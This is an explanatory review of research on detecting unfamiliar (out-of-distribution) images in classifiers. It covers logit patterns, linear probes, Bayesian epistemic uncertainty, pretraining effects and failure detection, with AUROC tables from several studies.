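*Mining the Shadows* (2026) reports that unfamiliar images with a high top logit still have a distinctive pattern in the remaining logits. According to the paper, such an image matches the local features of one class but lacks the broader features that class shares with related classes. A dog mistaken for a truck might have a high truck logit without the moderately high logits for other vehicles that a real truck would have. Using this pattern requires enough related classes, so it could hardly help the car-truck classifier.

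Confident mistakes may also be uncommon in some settings. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) describes a CIFAR-10 classifier that never learned the truck class and was rarely overconfident about trucks. A separate diffusion model, a type of image generator, gave one confidently mislabelled truck a much lower likelihood than correctly labelled images. These observations come from example images, not a measured error rate.

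Generative models can also be poor detectors. Li and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on ImageNet did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. They also give a simple case in which an accurate model of familiar data isn't the best detector. Familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred at 0, and unfamiliar ones follow the same curve centred at 2. Ranking numbers by their true density under the familiar curve amounts to ranking them by distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 86%. Ranking them from low to high gives 92%, but choosing that direction requires knowing that unfamiliar numbers tend to be higher.

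### What a detector could learn from the features

If the features contain enough information, a better score might still solve the problem. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ImageNet and unfamiliar images, then tested it on other images from the same datasets. Even with this advantage, which real detectors don't have, the classifier made errors on the harder datasets. Its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 95% even with the largest vision transformer.

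They call this shortfall irreducible, meaning that no score based on the features could remove it. This claim is too strong, because a linear classifier can only separate two groups with a flat boundary, and a more flexible classifier might find differences it misses.

The test is too generous in another respect. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, trained some linear classifiers on features of images from the same unfamiliar dataset used for testing, and others only on features from different unfamiliar datasets. They compared both with a score that uses no unfamiliar images and depends on how far an image's features are from the centre of each known class. The table gives mean AUROCs for 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 network designs.

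| Unfamiliar images used for fitting | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 80.8% |
| The same dataset as in the test | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| Other datasets only | 91.7% | 74.7% |

Most of the linear classifier's advantage came from recognising a particular dataset, and it disappeared when the dataset was new. On CIFAR-100, training on the wrong unfamiliar images was worse than using none. The 98.9% result also suggests that features usually differ between ImageNet and any given unfamiliar dataset, although some of the difference may be in style. The greater difficulty is knowing in advance which differences will matter.

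Li and colleagues found the same difficulty with the Mahalanobis method. When they used the unfamiliar images to select the most useful feature directions, its AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made the method worse at detecting other datasets.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) independently found a similar gap in tests that include documents and text. The study began as an audit of a detector that measures how a network's features change when parts of the network are switched off. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples of unfamiliar inputs could identify others from these measurements, with an AUROC between 87% and 100% across 19 settings. No detector fitted only to familiar data closed the gap.

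Balachandran also reports a failure with a simpler cause. One detector had an AUROC of only 32.6% on memos, a supposedly new class of document, because the training data included them. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

### Whether epistemic uncertainty fades with more data

Li and colleagues extend the argument to epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right rather than which label is right. They argue that it disappears as familiar data accumulate, because with unlimited data the posterior contracts until only one set of weights remains plausible. Every sampled network would then give the same prediction for every image, so mutual information would be zero everywhere. As in the two-hypothesis example, epistemic uncertainty could no longer reveal unfamiliar images.

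They demonstrated this by fitting a Bayesian last layer to fixed features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The layer classified airplanes, dogs and trucks, with a Laplace approximation to the posterior. As they added training images, the posterior narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single set of weights.

Kristiadi and colleagues' formula for a two-class Bayesian last layer illustrates the effect. Suppose the top logit of an unfamiliar image leads by 4 on average across sampled weights. If that lead has a variance of 40, the confidence is 73%. If ten times as much data reduces the variance to 4, the confidence rises to 92%. At a variance of 0.4 it reaches 98%, about the same as without Bayesian treatment.

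But the variance falls this way only where the training data provide information. Take a linear model with one weight, and let the prior variance and the noise variance both be 1. The posterior variance of the weight is

1 / (1 + Σⱼ aⱼ²)

where aⱼ is the value of the corresponding feature in training image j. If the feature equals 1 in 99 training images, the variance falls to 0.01. If it is zero in all of them, the variance stays at 1 however many images there are. An unfamiliar image that activates this feature would still produce high uncertainty.

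The experiment with a last layer is therefore little evidence about a whole network, where the weights in earlier layers are uncertain too. Many different sets of weights can give the same predictions on familiar images, and additional familiar images don't help distinguish between them. Their predictions for an unfamiliar image may still differ, depending on the network's design and the prior.

The same applies to an ensemble of ordinary finite networks. Li and colleagues include ensembles in their objection because averaging over them approximates a Bayesian average, but they didn't train any on growing datasets. More data should make the members agree on familiar images. They may still disagree on unfamiliar ones, but this isn't guaranteed.

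Earlier results give some indication of what happens in practice as training data grows. When Kendall and Gal trained on four times as many street scenes, epistemic variance fell on familiar scenes but rose slightly on indoor ones, so the contrast between them increased. However, their training set was small, and they used Monte Carlo dropout with a fixed rate, which may not behave like an exact posterior. In the small-data tests on MNIST, the Bayesian network's AUROC rose as the training set grew, but its lead over an ordinary network shrank.

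The objection is a good reason not to treat disagreement as a direct measure of novelty. But ensembles can still help on large datasets: in the tests on 200 ImageNet classes, averaging improved detection even though disagreement was a poor score.

### Pretraining on other classes

A network can learn about many more classes than it will have to recognise. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) fine-tuned vision transformers on CIFAR-100 after pretraining on ImageNet-21K. With CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution set, the best AUROC rose from about 85% in earlier work to 96%. They also tried the task and estimated their own AUROC at 96%, although they only had to remember the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

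The table compares several of their networks.

| Pretrained network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, with labels | 91.0% | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| The same, with shorter fine-tuning | 88.7% | 88.8% | 93.1% |
| Vision transformer, without labels | 89.0% | 81.3% | 88.8% |
| Large residual network, with labels | 91.6% | 83.7% | 90.1% |

Pretraining with labels improved out-of-distribution detection beyond its effect on accuracy. At about 89% accuracy, the MSP's AUROC was 7.6 points higher with labelled pretraining than without. The type of network also mattered, since the residual network was slightly more accurate than the transformers but had lower AUROCs than the transformers pretrained with labels.

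This reply addresses the argument directly, because a pretrained network has learned more than the differences between its final classes. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes is useful, but point out that the network may already have seen the supposedly new classes. ImageNet-21K, for example, includes dogs and trucks, which are also CIFAR-10 classes. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K were also much better than others of similar accuracy at detecting images from ImageNet-OOD, which is drawn from ImageNet-21K. However, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that on NINCO the benefit of pretraining was not substantially different for classes that overlapped with the pretraining data, so earlier exposure to the same classes is probably not the whole explanation.

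Examples of the actual unfamiliar classes help even more. With one labelled image from each CIFAR-10 class, Fort and colleagues raised the AUROC to 98.7%, but operators can do this only if they know what novelties to expect. Otherwise, the network can have trouble with novelties unlike its examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly classified bottles and cans as "other" but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

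In the CIFAR-10 experiment, training a network to be uncertain about a large set of outliers improved the detection of most new classes, but it also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes with a changed style or quality.

### Better classifiers

*Open-Set Recognition* argues instead that a classifier that is better at its ordinary task is also better at detecting new classes. In tests that held back some classes from small datasets, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95. With ImageNet classifiers of many designs, the correlation was 0.88 for new classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar ones. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 new ones, better training alone raised the MSP's AUROC from 57.7% to 82.7%.

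The paper explains the link through calibration. A more accurate classifier should also have better-calibrated probabilities, so its low confidence should be a more reliable warning. But calibration concerns how often predictions are correct on familiar images, and doesn't measure confidence on new classes.

Part of the link may arise because a more accurate network misclassifies fewer familiar images, and those are harder to tell from unfamiliar ones. In the tests of 56 ResNet-50 networks, the MSP's AUROC was 90.7% for correctly classified familiar images and 67.7% for misclassified ones. With an error rate of 20%, these figures give a combined AUROC of 86.1%. Halving the error rate raises it to 88.4%, even if the network's scores for unfamiliar images stay the same. An effect of this size could hardly account for the 25-point gain on TinyImageNet, so better training probably improved the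 features too.

Higher accuracy doesn't always improve detection, however. Krumpl and colleagues found that average detection improved with accuracy only up to about 76%, the level of the standard ResNet-50, and declined slightly above that. Some training techniques that raise accuracy, such as blending pairs of images, also narrow the range of the largest logits and increase the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that methods for coping with wrong training labels can restore accuracy without separating unfamiliar images from low-confidence errors.

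The success of better classifiers is compatible with this argument. Learning to separate the known classes more reliably often produces features that also help distinguish new classes, but the training does not guarantee this.

### Rejecting whatever the classifier would get wrong

An operator may not need to know why an image is risky. Xia and Bouganis define the loss from accepting an image as zero if its predicted label is correct, β if it is a misclassified familiar image, and 1 − β if it is unfamiliar. With β = 0.2, the loss from accepting an unfamiliar image is four times the loss from accepting a misclassified familiar one.

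This is failure detection, which changes the goal instead of answering the argument. Rejecting a photograph with two valid labels is still a problem if the classifier picks one of them, because a correct answer is lost. The new goal also doesn't help with the dog that the car-truck classifier confidently labels a truck. That label is wrong under either goal, but the detector accepts the image because its MSP is high.

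*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a study of brain recordings, found that the MSP reflected the classifier's uncertainty but separated familiar from unfamiliar recordings poorly. The classifier's accuracy on the unfamiliar recordings fell almost to chance. The study proposes running a separate, dedicated OOD detector alongside an uncertainty estimate and sending a recording to a human expert if either one flags it.
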